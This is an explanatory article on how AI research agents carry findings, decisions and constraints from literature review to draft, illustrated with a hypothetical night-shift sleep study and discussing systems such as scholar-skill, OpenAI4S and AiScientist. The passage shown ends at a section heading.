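# AI research agents that carry state from literature review to the finished draft

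## What is a research agent, and what does it have to remember?

A research agent is a language model that does research by running in a loop, calling tools such as literature search and code execution, and acting on the results. Programmers were the first to use such systems widely, and empirical researchers followed. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of the economists among them, regularly used coding agents, which can read and write files and run programs.

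An agent can do one job, such as cleaning a dataset, or work on a project from the first literature search to the finished draft. To do the latter, it has to remember what it found and decided at the start, perhaps for weeks. The sociologist Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, calls this cross-stage persistence and sees it as a break from earlier tools. What the agent has to remember depends on how the parts of a research project are connected.

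### The stages of a project

A stage is a part of a research project that has its own product, and surveys of the field differ on how many stages there are. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) lists six, from literature review to the complete paper. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists eight, and includes peer review, revision, and making posters and slides. For an ordinary empirical study in the social or health sciences, four stages cover most of the work: literature review, study design, analysis and draft.

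The literature review produces a list of references, estimates from earlier studies, ways of measuring the outcome, a gap in the research, and a set of papers that the researcher read and put aside. Study design turns this into a plan, with a hypothesis, a population, variables, a sample size and a choice of data. The analysis uses the plan and the data to produce code, estimates and tables. It also involves many small decisions, such as which observations to drop or how to treat missing values, and some failed attempts. The draft draws on all of this, and a sentence on the study's limitations may depend on something the researcher noticed in the first week.

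A handoff is the passing of material from one stage, session or agent to the next. Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, list what has to stay available over the many steps of producing a manuscript: outlines, source selections, methodological decisions, experimental outcomes, caveats to claims, reviewers' comments and edits. Only some of this material appears in the published paper. Kong and colleagues point out that a reviewer's criticism can send authors back for more experiments, so a decision from the design stage can matter again after the draft is complete.

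### A study of night-shift work and sleep

In a hypothetical study, with invented numbers throughout, a researcher wants to know how much less hospital staff sleep when they work nights. The hospital can supply sleep-tracker records for 600 employees, half on night shifts and half on day shifts.

During the literature review, the researcher reads two papers on sleep in night workers. Paper A reports that they sleep 30 minutes less per 24 hours, with a standard deviation of 75 minutes, which gives a standardised effect size of 0.4 (30/75). Paper B reports a loss of two hours, but its trackers recorded sleep only between ten at night and six in the morning, so they missed any sleep the night workers got during the day. The researcher therefore rejects Paper B and decides to measure sleep over the full 24 hours.

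At the design stage the effect size goes to work. A standard formula for comparing two averages gives the number of people that each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the 5% significance level:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.68}{0.16} = 98$$

The researcher rounds up, puts the records of 100 night workers and 100 day workers into a separate file, and rules that this file stays closed until the analysis plan is final. The other 400 records are free for exploration. The researcher sets this rule because, as Gunsilius and colleagues explain, the usual guarantee behind a p-value assumes that the analyst chose the hypothesis before looking at the data that test it.

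Three things from these early weeks have to last:

- the effect size of 0.4 from Paper A
- the reason for rejecting Paper B
- the instruction not to open the held-out file

These are three different kinds of information. The effect size is a number with a source, and the agent will need both when the draft compares the new estimate with the old one. The reason for rejecting Paper B is a judgement. It determines how the analysis defines sleep, and the agent will need it again when a later search turns up Paper B or a reviewer asks why the draft omits the paper. The instruction is a side constraint, which is a lasting limit on how the agent does the task, separate from the goal. Following it leaves almost no trace in the study's outputs, since no table or line of code shows that the agent left a file unopened.

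### What the model keeps between calls

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce an answer, it draws a token from the predicted distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats. The input text is the context, and the part that holds the user's instructions is the prompt. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to a mathematical function, $f(p) \rightarrow a$, which takes a prompt *p* and returns an answer *a*. Using the model does not change its parameters, so it keeps nothing from the exchange after the call.

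Chatbots nevertheless seem to follow a conversation because the surrounding software resends the earlier messages with each new one. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, so developers have to send the full history with every request. That history is the model's only record of the conversation, and developers can even write Claude's earlier answers themselves. A newer feature, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers without changing the model. Developers then send only what is new, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

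Because the software resends the conversation on every turn, the total number of tokens sent grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. *Stateful Inference for Low-Latency Multi-Agent Tool Calling* (2026) gives the example of an agent with 200 tokens of standing instructions whose conversation grows by 150 tokens per turn. On the fifth turn the software sends about 950 tokens, of which about 150 are new. Over the five turns it sends 3,250 tokens for a conversation of 950. Providers reduce the repeated computation by caching, which means storing the computation for text that the model has already processed. Mason (2026) recorded 857 working sessions for *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*, and 93.5% of the input tokens came from such a cache. But cached text still takes up room in the context.

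### How a model becomes an agent

On its own, a model can only produce text, but tool calls make it an agent. Gunsilius and colleagues describe how these work. The model writes text in a prescribed format that names a tool and its arguments, such as a search engine and a query. An ordinary program, the harness, reads this text, runs the tool, and appends the result to the context. It then sends the longer context back to the model, which writes either another tool call or a final answer.

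In the night-shift study, the loop might begin with a search for "night shift sleep duration". The harness returns twenty abstracts. The model then outputs a call to open Paper A, whose full text is added to the context. After opening a few more papers, it writes a short script to compute the sample size. Nobody set this order in advance. Gunsilius and colleagues note that people now mostly use the word "agent" for systems in which the model chooses the actions and their order, rather than for workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the sequence of model calls.

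Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. This distinction explains why Zhang is right to describe agents as persistent and the textbook is also right to describe language models as functions without memory. An agent keeps information only in the harness or in files, and the harness has to put it back into the context before the model can use it. The same is true of the notes that some harnesses let the model write and keep from one session to the next.

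The context window is the maximum amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. Mason uses 200,000 tokens as a typical figure and describes growth from 4,000 to more than a million. Mason also compares the window to a computer's working memory, and files and databases to its disk. The comparison is useful for research agents because it distinguishes text that is stored from text the model can currently use. A note on disk affects the model's next output only if a tool call or the harness copies its text into the window. *LiveMem* (2026) explains that text that has left the window can influence later output only if some surrounding system retrieves it or a representation of it.

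The papers, data summaries, error messages and drafts of a full project easily exceed the context window. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that research agents need some form of memory because projects run for days to months, and earlier decisions, findings and conventions have to carry over from session to session. When a single session outgrows the window, the software can replace the history with a shorter version, a step that developers call compaction.

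An agent has to carry its state. In a short task, the state is nearly the same as the context. Most agents choose each action based on the whole accumulated history, so the context serves as the state, as *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) observes. A research project needs a broader definition, so state here means everything from earlier work that can affect what the agent does next, including instructions, sources, decisions, data, code, results and failed attempts, wherever the system stores them.

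### Tools for one stage and systems for several

Much of the AI software that researchers use serves a single stage. Elicit is a search tool for the literature review. According to Times Higher Education, it searches Semantic Scholar, a database of more than 200 million scholarly publications, along with PubMed and OpenAlex, and finds papers by meaning as well as by keyword. LSE's *Literature Review* recommends it for speeding up exploratory reviews, but not systematic ones, which aim to find every relevant study. Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot can help with the analysis by writing and correcting the script that estimates the difference in sleep.

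Prism, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is an editor for scientific papers with a built-in model that can work with the open paper's structure, equations and references. HKUST Library's *Prism* notes that writers therefore no longer have to copy and paste between a chatbot and the editor. OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* presents the product as a first step toward fixing a wider problem, which is that researchers move all day between editors, PDFs, reference managers and separate chat windows. Prism brings the writing work together, but the findings still have to come from elsewhere.

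Each of these tools offers within-stage assistance, which means it helps with one part of the project and a person then decides what to take into the next. OpenScientist, which its developers described in *Nature Medicine* in November 2026, covers more of the project. A scientist defines the question and, according to Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026), the system searches the literature, generates hypotheses, runs the analyses and reports what it found. *Autonomous scientific discovery* (Guo, Di and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such systems from task-level tools by how they connect the steps, with results from one step helping to determine the next. Some systems also divide the work among several agents. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) presents a pipeline in which a controlling program manages research agents that work in parallel,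 from drafting tasks to writing the report, so handoffs occur between agents as well as between stages.

The same product can fall on either side of this line. A researcher who asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for one regression script gets within-stage assistance. Zhang's scholar-skill, a plugin for Claude Code, runs from the first idea to manuscript submission. The two uses may rely on the same underlying model, but they differ in how much of the project's state passes through the software.

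### Who carries the three items

In the night-shift study, the arrangement of tools settles who has to bring each item forward.

| Item | Separate tools | One agent for the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size of 0.4 from Paper A | The researcher copies it from the search tool into the sample-size calculation, and later into the draft | The number enters the context when the agent opens Paper A; the harness resends it, or the agent saves it in a file and reads it again |
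| Reason for rejecting Paper B | The researcher remembers it or keeps a note in a reference manager | A sentence in the session's history or in the agent's notes, which the harness must supply again at the analysis and the draft |
| Instruction not to open the held-out file | The researcher keeps the file away from the coding assistant | The researcher states it once; the harness must include it in the context of every later call |

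With separate tools, only the researcher is present at every stage. Elicit doesn't need the held-out file, and Prism doesn't need the reason Paper B was dropped. Some information takes no effort to carry between stages. A researcher who has spent an afternoon on Paper B's defective trackers will define sleep over 24 hours without looking anything up, and doesn't have to explain the rule about the held-out file to a coding assistant that never receives it.

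With one agent, the researcher can leave the handoffs to the system. Every item then has to exist as text or as a file, and the text has to be in the context window when it is needed. The effect size is needed for the sample-size calculation and again for the discussion section of the draft, and the agent can reopen Paper A if necessary to find it. The reason for rejecting Paper B is harder to look up because it isn't in the paper; it came from comparing the paper's method with the purpose of the study. The instruction about the held-out file matters at every step of the analysis, since the file may well be in the same project folder as the other 400 records. The researcher can also set the harness's permissions so that it refuses to open the file, whether or not the instruction is in the model's context.

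## Why might carrying state across stages be a difference in kind?

Zhang claims that agents that carry state from one stage to the next differ in kind from earlier research tools. This is a stronger claim than saying that they do an old job faster, which would be only a difference in degree. He bases it on a history of automation in social science and a contrast between chatbots and agents, and illustrates it with his own system.

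### Zhang's argument

Zhang divides the history of research automation into four waves.

| Period | What software took over | What stayed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s to 1990s | Computation, with packages such as SPSS and Stata | Reasoning and interpretation |
| 2000s | Data collection, for example by web scraping and online surveys | Study design and interpretation |
| 2010s | Text analysis and pattern recognition | Theory and framing |
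| From 2024 | Reasoning in many steps | An open question |

Zhang argues that until 2024, researchers gave software the work that followed rules and did the reasoning themselves. SPSS could fit a regression and even pick its variables by statistical criteria, but it couldn't supply a theoretical reason for including them. Language models now produce study designs, causal diagrams and arguments for one method over another, so Zhang concludes that software is automating reasoning for the first time.

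Zhang describes a chatbot as a system that answers one query and has no memory, no access to files and no way to run code. An agent, in his account, works through many steps. It can read and write files, run R or Stata, search the reference manager Zotero, and start other agents to work in parallel.

Earlier AI tools helped within a stage, for instance by improving code or checking grammar. Agents can work across stages, "maintaining state from literature review through analysis to manuscript drafting". Zhang thinks this cross-stage persistence makes "vibe researching" possible. The phrase adapts "vibe coding", AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's 2025 term for describing a program in plain language and accepting the model's code without reading it. In vibe researching, the scholar describes a question and agents do most of the work of answering it.

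The argument combines two claims, that software now does some of the reasoning and that it carries results from stage to stage. Software can do one without the other. For example, a chatbot that proposes a study design does only the first, and a script that feeds a cleaned data file into a regression does only the second. Several of the objections to Zhang apply to only one of these claims.

### The scholar-skill system

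Zhang's example is scholar-skill, the Claude Code plugin, which contains 26 skills. Each skill is a set of instructions for one kind of work, with its own reference documents, code templates and checklists. A controlling skill runs them in 18 phases, from a data-safety check to resubmission after a rejection. The work has to pass checks called gates before it moves to the next stage. Zhang counts 53 quality gate items and five hard stops, where the pipeline can't continue until the work meets a minimum standard. The hard stops cover data safety, literature and theory, readiness to draft, citations, and ethics.

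Three of its records show how the system carries state:

- **A search log.** During the literature review, the system saves the log to disk after every query, so that compaction of the context can't erase the record of what it has searched.
- **A pool of verified citations.** Before drafting, the system builds a list of references that it has confirmed in the researcher's Zotero library. The draft may cite only these, because Zhang treats the model's own recollection of papers as unreliable. A later check compares every citation with the pool and replaces any that it can't match with a note that a citation is needed.
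- **A registry of tables and figures.** The system numbers everything that the analysis produced, and the results section has to mention each item. When it later assembles the files for replication, it uses the registry to find tables that the paper never mentions and tables that the paper mentions but no script produced.

In the night-shift study, the log would list the search that found Papers A and B, the pool would contain Paper A, and the registry would number the table of average sleep. None of these records is an obvious place to keep the instruction not to open the held-out file, so that instruction would have to persist in the context or the project's notes.

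Zhang built scholar-skill himself, and he acknowledges that a single system may not represent others. He offers a conceptual framework but doesn't test it with a controlled experiment or user study. scholar-skill therefore shows that software can carry sources and results through a whole project, but not that doing so made the papers better or saved much time. To test those effects, someone would have to run the same projects with the same model and have a person handle the handoffs between stages.

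### Where Feng and Liu draw the line

The computer scientists Yebo Feng and Yang Liu take up the same term in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*. They define vibe researching as a way of working in which a person supplies direction, intuition and critical judgment, while agents do the labour-intensive parts in response to instructions in ordinary language. To separate this from the ordinary use of tools, they set three conditions, all of which have to hold:

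1. The researcher delegates a task that takes several actions to complete.
2. The agent makes the intermediate decisions on its own, and the researcher inspects the work only at checkpoints.
3. The instruction in ordinary language remains the main statement of what the researcher wants, and the agent works out the concrete steps.

Asking ChatGPT to rephrase a paragraph fails the first condition, so it counts as tool assistance. Their example of a task that meets all three conditions is to survey the recent literature on a way of adapting AI models, pick the three most promising methods, reimplement them on an internal benchmark and produce a comparison table. The agents might work on this for hours between checkpoints.

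Feng and Liu don't mention stages in any of their conditions. One of their examples of a multi-step task is to search for related papers, summarise the five most relevant and look for a consensus on methods, all of which is part of the literature review. A researcher could practise vibe researching for weeks without carrying anything into an analysis, and a scripted pipeline could carry files through every stage of a project and still fail the third condition. Feng and Liu's criterion is about delegation, and memory matters only as one of the things that let an agent work unsupervised. They give Zhang partial support at best, because the threshold they argue for depends more on how people use agents than on what the agents retain.

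### A continuum of autonomy

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, doubts that a sharp line separates assistants from agents. Products usually called assistants, such as ChatGPT Deep Research, already carry out long tasks with some independence, and he places assistants and agents at different points on a continuum of autonomy. Feng and Liu also accept a continuum, and say their criterion marks a threshold on it. Zhang calls the move from assistant to agent "the critical threshold", which is an odd description if autonomy increases evenly along the continuum.

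The best reply is that autonomy and persistence are different properties. An agent can search the literature unsupervised for six hours and still leave the researcher to carry its findings to the next tool. It is usually clear who carried a single item across a single handoff. For example, either the researcher copied the effect size of 0.4 into the sample-size calculation or the software put it there.

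This doesn't settle the objection, because a project has hundreds of such handoffs and software can handle any share of them, from none to all. An agent may also carry an item in full, in part or in a garbled summary. To establish a difference in kind, Zhang therefore needs to show not only that software can carry state, but also that something else changes once it carries enough.

### Older software that carried state

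Scientists had software that passed results between stages long before language models. An (2026), in *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, notes that workflow systems already encoded multi-step pipelines, let researchers rerun them, and recorded the data and code behind a result (its provenance). *Tavaxy*, from 2012, describes a medical workflow that starts with short DNA sequences from one patient and can end with a diagnostic report. Each program passes its output to the next.

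In some ways these systems carry results more dependably than an agent does. *Scalable Workflows and Reproducible Data Analysis for Genomics* describes one of them, Snakemake, in which the user writes rules listing the files each step needs and produces. Snakemake links the rules into a graph, compares the files' time stamps, and reruns only the steps whose results are missing or out of date. If the hospital corrected some sleep records, Snakemake would recompute the averages and every table that depends on them the next time the researcher asked for those tables. An agent that has the old average in a summary has no built-in way to make sure it gets updated.

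Shin, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era*, go further and describe workflows and agents with the same mathematics. Both are state machines, which move from one condition to another according to a rule. For a traditional workflow, the rule is

$$\delta : S \times \Sigma \rightarrow S$$

where *S* is the set of stages and *Σ* the possible events and data. Given the current stage and what has just happened, *δ* fixes the next stage. A more adaptive system also takes feedback into account, and a learning system revises *δ* in the light of its history. At the top of their scale, an agent can replace the whole machine *M* with a new one:

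$$M' = \Omega(M, C, G)$$

Here *C* is the context, *G* the goals, and *Ω* the process that redesigns the machine. Shin and colleagues conclude that the move to autonomous science should be "an evolution rather than a revolution".

Shin and colleagues note that traditional workflow systems need the whole pipeline defined before it runs, and they concede that going straight from current systems to autonomous ones would be a "disruptive disjoint leap". A formalism general enough to cover both a script and a laboratory that redesigns itself will also leave out many differences between them, so sharing a formalism doesn't settle much about whether they differ in kind.

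Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates workflows from agents by whether a programmer or the model sets the path, much as Gunsilius and colleagues do. This distinction helps Zhang less than it seems to, because he laid out scholar-skill's 18 phases beforehand. At the top level the system therefore looks like a workflow, though the work inside the phases is more agent-like.

The stronger reply is that an agent can pass information between stages that no programmer planned for. Snakemake can carry a table of average sleep because someone wrote a rule for that file. It can't carry the reason for rejecting Paper B unless a programmer foresaw that reason, gave it a format and wrote a later step to use it. A language-model agent can keep the reason as a sentence and apply it when Paper B comes up again.

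*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a system with both kinds of handoff. The system sends an idea to the experiment stage in a structured file that encodes the hypothesis, the task setup and the measures of success. A workflow engine could also pass such a file. For the writing stage, a language model condenses the journal of experiments. Because the model helps determine which results and observations reach the writing stage, a difference in kind is easier to defend for this handoff than for the structured file.

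#### A robot that also reasoned

Zhang's history omits Adam, a robotic laboratory that Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues describe in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (2010). They commissioned it at the end of 2005 to find the genes behind certain yeast enzymes. Adam derived hypotheses from a logical model of yeast metabolism, designed growth experiments to test them, ran the experiments with robot arms and analysed the growth curves. The results could then update the model for the next cycle. Adam confirmed 12 of the 20 hypotheses it formed about 13 enzymes.

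*Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* credits the robot scientist with the advance from automated execution to automated reasoning, and *Automating the practice of science* calls Adam the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge. Zhang's "for the first time" is therefore wrong for science as a whole, although his history covers only the social sciences. Adam reasoned and carried its state from hypothesis to result and back.

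Adam lacked breadth, because its basic hypotheses all paired a gene with a class of enzyme. Sparkes and colleagues report one incorrect conclusion, about a gene that also helps regulate metabolism through a kinase, a type of enzyme that modifies other proteins. Adam couldn't account for this because its model couldn't represent such regulation. An agent that had read about kinases could have carried that information forward in plain words, though it might still have failed to use it. Zhang's claim therefore has to be narrowed to say that the new development is software that carries material in ordinary language, without a format someone designed for it, and reasons with it in later stages.

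### Stateless models and chatbots with memory

Zhang's claim concerns the model together with its harness, so it doesn't depend on the model keeping anything between calls. Anthropic offers the two separately. Its Messages API gives developers direct access to a model, and Claude Managed Agents adds a ready-made harness for long-running tasks. Researchers have always had files, but the change that matters is that a harness can put an earlier decision back in front of the model when no person remembers to do it.

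In practice the harness often does only part of this. Feng and Liu report that current setups tend to rely on project files the agent reads at the start of a session, conversation logs, and researchers telling the agent what they established last time. In the last case, the researcher is still carrying the state. An agent can therefore carry the list of references across stages but not the definition of sleep.

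Zhang's contrast looks dated because chatbots now have memory. He wrote in March 2026 that a chatbot has no memory across exchanges, but according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT gained saved memories in April 2024 and began to draw on past conversations more broadly in April 2025. In 2026 OpenAI rebuilt the feature, which now synthesises memories in the background. OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT carries useful facts forward and respects lasting constraints, such as a user's vegetarian diet. That constraint is similar in form to the rule about the held-out file.

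Still, remembering a user is different from keeping the records of a project. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* says that ChatGPT doesn't remember every detail of past chats. That is acceptable for dinner recommendations, but a sample-size calculation needs the exact effect size and its source. Automatic updating can also be wrong for research. ChatGPT's memory is sensibly designed to change "you're going to Singapore" to "you went to Singapore" once the trip is over, but an analysis plan should stay as it was when the researcher finalized it, with any later change recorded as a change. The argument for a difference in kind would be stronger if Zhang dropped the chatbot comparison and based it on what a system keeps for later stages, whatever the system is called.

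### Zhang's boundary for delegation

One objection comes from Zhang's own framework, which classifies research tasks in two ways. Codifiability is how far someone can break a task into explicit steps. The tacit knowledge requirement is how much the task depends on what experts know but can't fully put into words, such as whether a question still interests the leading people in a field. Together these give four types of task, shown here with examples from the night-shift study.

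| Type of task | Potential for automation | Tacit knowledge needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | High | Low | Computing average sleep for each group |
| Communication | Medium to high | Medium | Drafting the discussion |
| Planning | Medium | High | Choosing a design that separates night work from its other causes |
| Formulation | Low | Very high | Seeing that the question is worth asking |

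Zhang concludes that the boundary between what to delegate and what to keep "cuts through every stage". In a literature review, for example, searching is easy to delegate but judging which findings are credible is not. If the important boundary lies inside the stages, it is hard to see why crossing from one stage to another should be a difference in kind.

Part of the answer is that the framework is about who should do a task, while cross-stage persistence is about who carries its result to where somebody needs it next. An agent could carry a judgment that a human made, as when the researcher rejects Paper B and the agent stores the reason.

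Under this framework, though, an agent can carry a judgment only after someone has put it into words. A researcher can easily record that the trackers missed daytime sleep, but may never write down a vague sense that the hospital's staff wear them carelessly. That impression then won't be in any file when the agent drafts the limitations section, though a researcher drafting that section might well remember it. If Zhang is right that tacit judgment matters in every stage, an agent that carries everything on record still has an incomplete version of the project.

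### Three tests

It would help to agree on what a difference in kind should look like in practice, because arguments about definitions can't settle whether carrying state across stages is one. Three tests seem reasonable.

Carrying state across stages might give an agent an ability that separate tools lack, such as checking a finished paper against the project's history. *YouRA* (2026) presents a ten-stage system in which a reviewing step compares the manuscript with documents from earlier stages. Separate tools can't do this on their own because the writing tool never receives those documents. A person could upload them, however, so the ability counts as a difference in kind only if uploading works clearly worse for the same effort, perhaps because nobody knows which of several hundred decisions to upload. A comparison should use the same model throughout and vary only how the state is carried.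 *ScholarStack* (2026) has begun to compare ways of carrying it.

Carrying state across stages might be a difference in kind because it can cause failures that can't arise within one stage. To identify such a failure, a researcher could run each stage separately with correct inputs. If every stage succeeds but the full project still fails, the fault lies in the connection between stages. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) warns that weaknesses in how the literature is handled spread to every later part of the work. That spread alone proves little about agents, since a person who copies the wrong effect size causes the same problem.

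Feng and Liu give a more telling case, in which a literature agent and an analysis agent define the topic slightly differently. In the night-shift study, one might count sleep over 24 hours and the other only sleep between ten at night and six in the morning. Each would do its own job well, but the draft would compare two numbers that measure different things. Feng and Liu also note that old decisions can mislead an agent that retrieves them after they no longer apply, which can happen only because the system kept them. Human co-authors make both kinds of mistake too, so the test should also measure whether the mistakes become more frequent or harder to notice when software carries the state.

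Carrying state across stages may change who checks the handoffs. When the researcher copies 0.4 from a search tool into the sample-size formula, they at least see the number, and may recall which paper it came from and how that paper measured sleep. An agent can make the same handoff without anyone looking. Zhang worries about a "verification gap", that people can't reliably check work they took no part in producing. If no one looks at the handoffs, that worry would extend to the links between pieces of work.

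The answer here depends on how the work is arranged as much as on the technology. In Feng and Liu's scheme, a person controls the entry and exit of every phase. The fully automated systems they contrast it with use much the same kinds of memory and tools, but a controlling agent or a fixed pipeline manages the phases. Scholar-skill combines the two approaches, since it prompts the user to confirm each drafted section but automatically compares the citations with its pool. Two laboratories could install the same software and get opposite answers if one reads the material at each checkpoint and the other just clicks "continue".

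## How do agents carry state between stages, and what does it make possible?

A research agent can keep earlier work in the live context, in a summary, in files, in a structured store that it queries, or in a checkpoint of the whole workspace. Most systems combine several of these. The choice affects how much earlier work the system keeps and whether the model will see it again when it needs it.

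### Five ways to keep earlier work

The simplest way for an agent to carry state is in its live context, which the harness resends with every call. Developers still decide what to resend. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a case from ARC, a family of puzzle tests for AI. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped the oldest actions too. With a harness that kept the reasoning and compacted old history instead of cutting it off, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. Both changes were made at once, so it isn't clear which one mattered more.

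A summary lets a session continue past the limit of the context window, but the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out. Summarizing can also save a lot of money. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (Jabbarvaziri, 2026) compared two versions of an agent that repeatedly changes a program, runs it and looks at the score. One version resent the full list of past experiments each time. The other kept that list outside the prompt and sent only the best result so far, the last five experiments and some short notes on strategy. Over 15 rounds of tuning a classifier, the second version used 2,492 tokens instead of 24,465. Over 40 rounds of speeding up a slow program, it used about 627,000 instead of 1,275,000. The final results were about equally good. This was a small test, with one inexpensive model and three runs per condition, and the second version took three times as long on the first task. In both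 tasks, the current best attempt probably contained most of what the agent needed to know. Leaving out past work is riskier in a literature review, where the agent may need a paper it rejected weeks ago.

Files outlast the session and can hold a complete table or the exact wording of a decision. Scholar-skill keeps its search log and citation pool in files. But a note on why the researcher rejected a paper doesn't help if the agent finds the paper again and doesn't look for the note.

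A structured store keeps records in fixed fields, so an agent can retrieve only the ones it needs, such as every paper that measured sleep over the full 24 hours. Jabbarvaziri's larger, production version of the agent has one tool that returns the 20 most recent experiments and another that runs database queries on all the experiments. Queries can only search the fields that were recorded, so if nobody recorded the hours when a study's trackers were running, no query will find the studies that missed daytime sleep.

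A checkpoint saves the agent's workspace, including code, data, trained models and half-finished results. *ScienceFlow* (ScienceFlow Team, Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, 2026) argues that long projects need checkpoints because a text summary can't reconstruct a working program and its data. For example, if the agent keeps only a note that a model reached 90% accuracy, it can't use that model to make predictions.

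### What survives a restart

*OpenAI4S* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates four properties that the word "persistent" can cover: live memory, durable files, verified recovery and rerunnable science. A system can have any of the first three without the one that follows it. (The lead author is Gongbo Zhang, not the sociologist who built scholar-skill, and the system comes from Peking University and its partners, not from OpenAI.)

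OpenAI4S runs code in a kernel, a background process that keeps variables in memory from one piece of code to the next. In the night-shift study, an agent could load the 400 exploratory records, fit a statistical model of sleep, and use the model for hours without repeating either step. This live memory disappears when the process stops.

The cleaned data and the figures survive if the agent saved them as files. OpenAI4S also keeps a copy of each file it captures, with a hash, a short code computed from the contents that shows whether the file has changed. But the fitted model existed only in the kernel, so the files alone may not be enough to restore it.

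To recover state, OpenAI4S identifies which earlier pieces of code it can safely rerun, runs them, and checks that the expected variables exist and that the files match their hashes. If a check fails, it reports an incomplete recovery. It saves checkpoints on a best-effort basis, so it can have a record of a piece of code without a matching checkpoint.

To rerun the work, a colleague at another hospital would also need the same software versions and outside databases. OpenAI4S can export the whole session as a package, but it cannot yet rebuild the scientific environment from that package on a new machine.

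Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 36 tasks in chemistry, biology and materials science, scoring accuracy, completeness and reproducibility on a combined scale from 0 to 10. OpenAI4S averaged 7.83, while Claude Code averaged 5.79 to 6.36, depending on which of three models it ran. These scores are weak evidence about persistence, because the systems also differed in their models, prompts and scientific tools, and the scoring rewards the kind of record-keeping that OpenAI4S was built for. Without the protein tasks, its lead over the best competitor shrinks to about 0.04 points. Every system, including OpenAI4S, did poorly on rerunnability. This may be the more useful result, since it suggests that an agent can carry state through a whole project and still produce work that other people can't repeat.

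### AiScientist and its shared files

*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, a system built around shared files, and tests it without them. AiScientist starts from a research specification, such as a machine-learning paper, and tries to produce working code that achieves the reported results. An agent called the Orchestrator decides what to do next and can call on specialist agents to read the paper, rank the tasks, write the code or run the experiments.

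A specialist works for a while and then stops, and the next call starts a new one. Anything the new specialist needs from earlier work therefore has to be in the shared workspace. The Orchestrator doesn't read the whole workspace either. It gets short summaries and a map:

$$m_t = \mathcal{M}(W_t; \sigma)$$

Here $W_t$ is the workspace at step *t*, and $\sigma$ is a set of rules that gives each file's purpose, who may read it, who may write to it, and how it may change. The function $\mathcal{M}$ turns these into a compact index, $m_t$. Agents start from the index and open only the files that look relevant.

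The rules allow three kinds of change:

- **Append-only** files grow but never lose anything. They hold logs of experiments and diagnoses of failures.
- **Versioned** files have one current version, with the earlier ones still available. Plans, analyses and reports belong here.
- **Mutable** files can be overwritten freely. They hold short-lived information about what the system is doing.

In the night-shift study, a failed regression would belong in an append-only log, since the agent may otherwise try it again. The analysis plan should be versioned so that anyone can see whether and when the definition of sleep changed. A note that the agent is halfway through a table can be mutable, because nobody will need it later.

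At each step the Orchestrator chooses an action $a_t$ from its own tools and the available specialists, using its own short context $c_t$ and the map:

$$a_t = \pi_0(c_t, m_t)$$

If it calls specialist *j* with an instruction $d_t$, the specialist reads what it needs from the workspace and returns two things, a summary $s_t$ and a set of changes $\Delta W_t$. A further function, $\mathcal{U}$, applies the changes to the workspace:

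$$(s_t, \Delta W_t) = \pi_j(d_t, m_t; W_t)$$

$$W_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(W_t, \Delta W_t)$$

Specialists send the Orchestrator a summary and write the details to files. This keeps the Orchestrator's context short, but information can get lost at two points. Suppose a system like this ran the night-shift study and the analysis specialist noticed that a dozen trackers had recorded nothing on Sundays. The specialist might mention only in its summary that the regression had finished. The missing Sunday data would then reach the limitations section only if the specialist recorded the problem in a file and a later agent opened that file.

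Chen and colleagues tested AiScientist on two benchmarks. In PaperBench, an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and earns points for each part it gets right. AiScientist scored 30.52 with the model Gemini-3-Flash and 33.73 with GLM-5, beating the best comparable agents using the same models by 9.92 and 11.15 points. MLE-Bench Lite consists of 22 competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, and a system earns a medal if its result would have ranked high enough on the original leaderboard. AiScientist won medals in 81.82% of the competitions with either model.

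In an ablation that removed the shared files, the GLM-5 version's PaperBench score fell by 6.41 points to 27.32. Its medal rate on MLE-Bench Lite fell by 31.82 points to 50%, a drop equivalent to seven of the 22 competitions.

The reduced system still produced valid submissions and won about as many bronze medals, but it won far fewer silver and gold ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the files matter less for getting a first version to work than for later rounds of improvement. This seems plausible, since the full system started more slowly than two rival agents, AIDE and OpenAI's Codex, but kept improving after they had levelled off. However, medals reflect only the final score, not when a run fell behind, so the conclusion about later rounds is partly an inference from which medals were lost.

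On PaperBench, the higher-scoring runs without the files used many more steps on coding and experiments than the lower-scoring ones, while the higher-scoring runs with the files put more of their effort into checking. Agents that can't look up what they already know may have to succeed by trying more things.

### How much of the loss is due to persistence?

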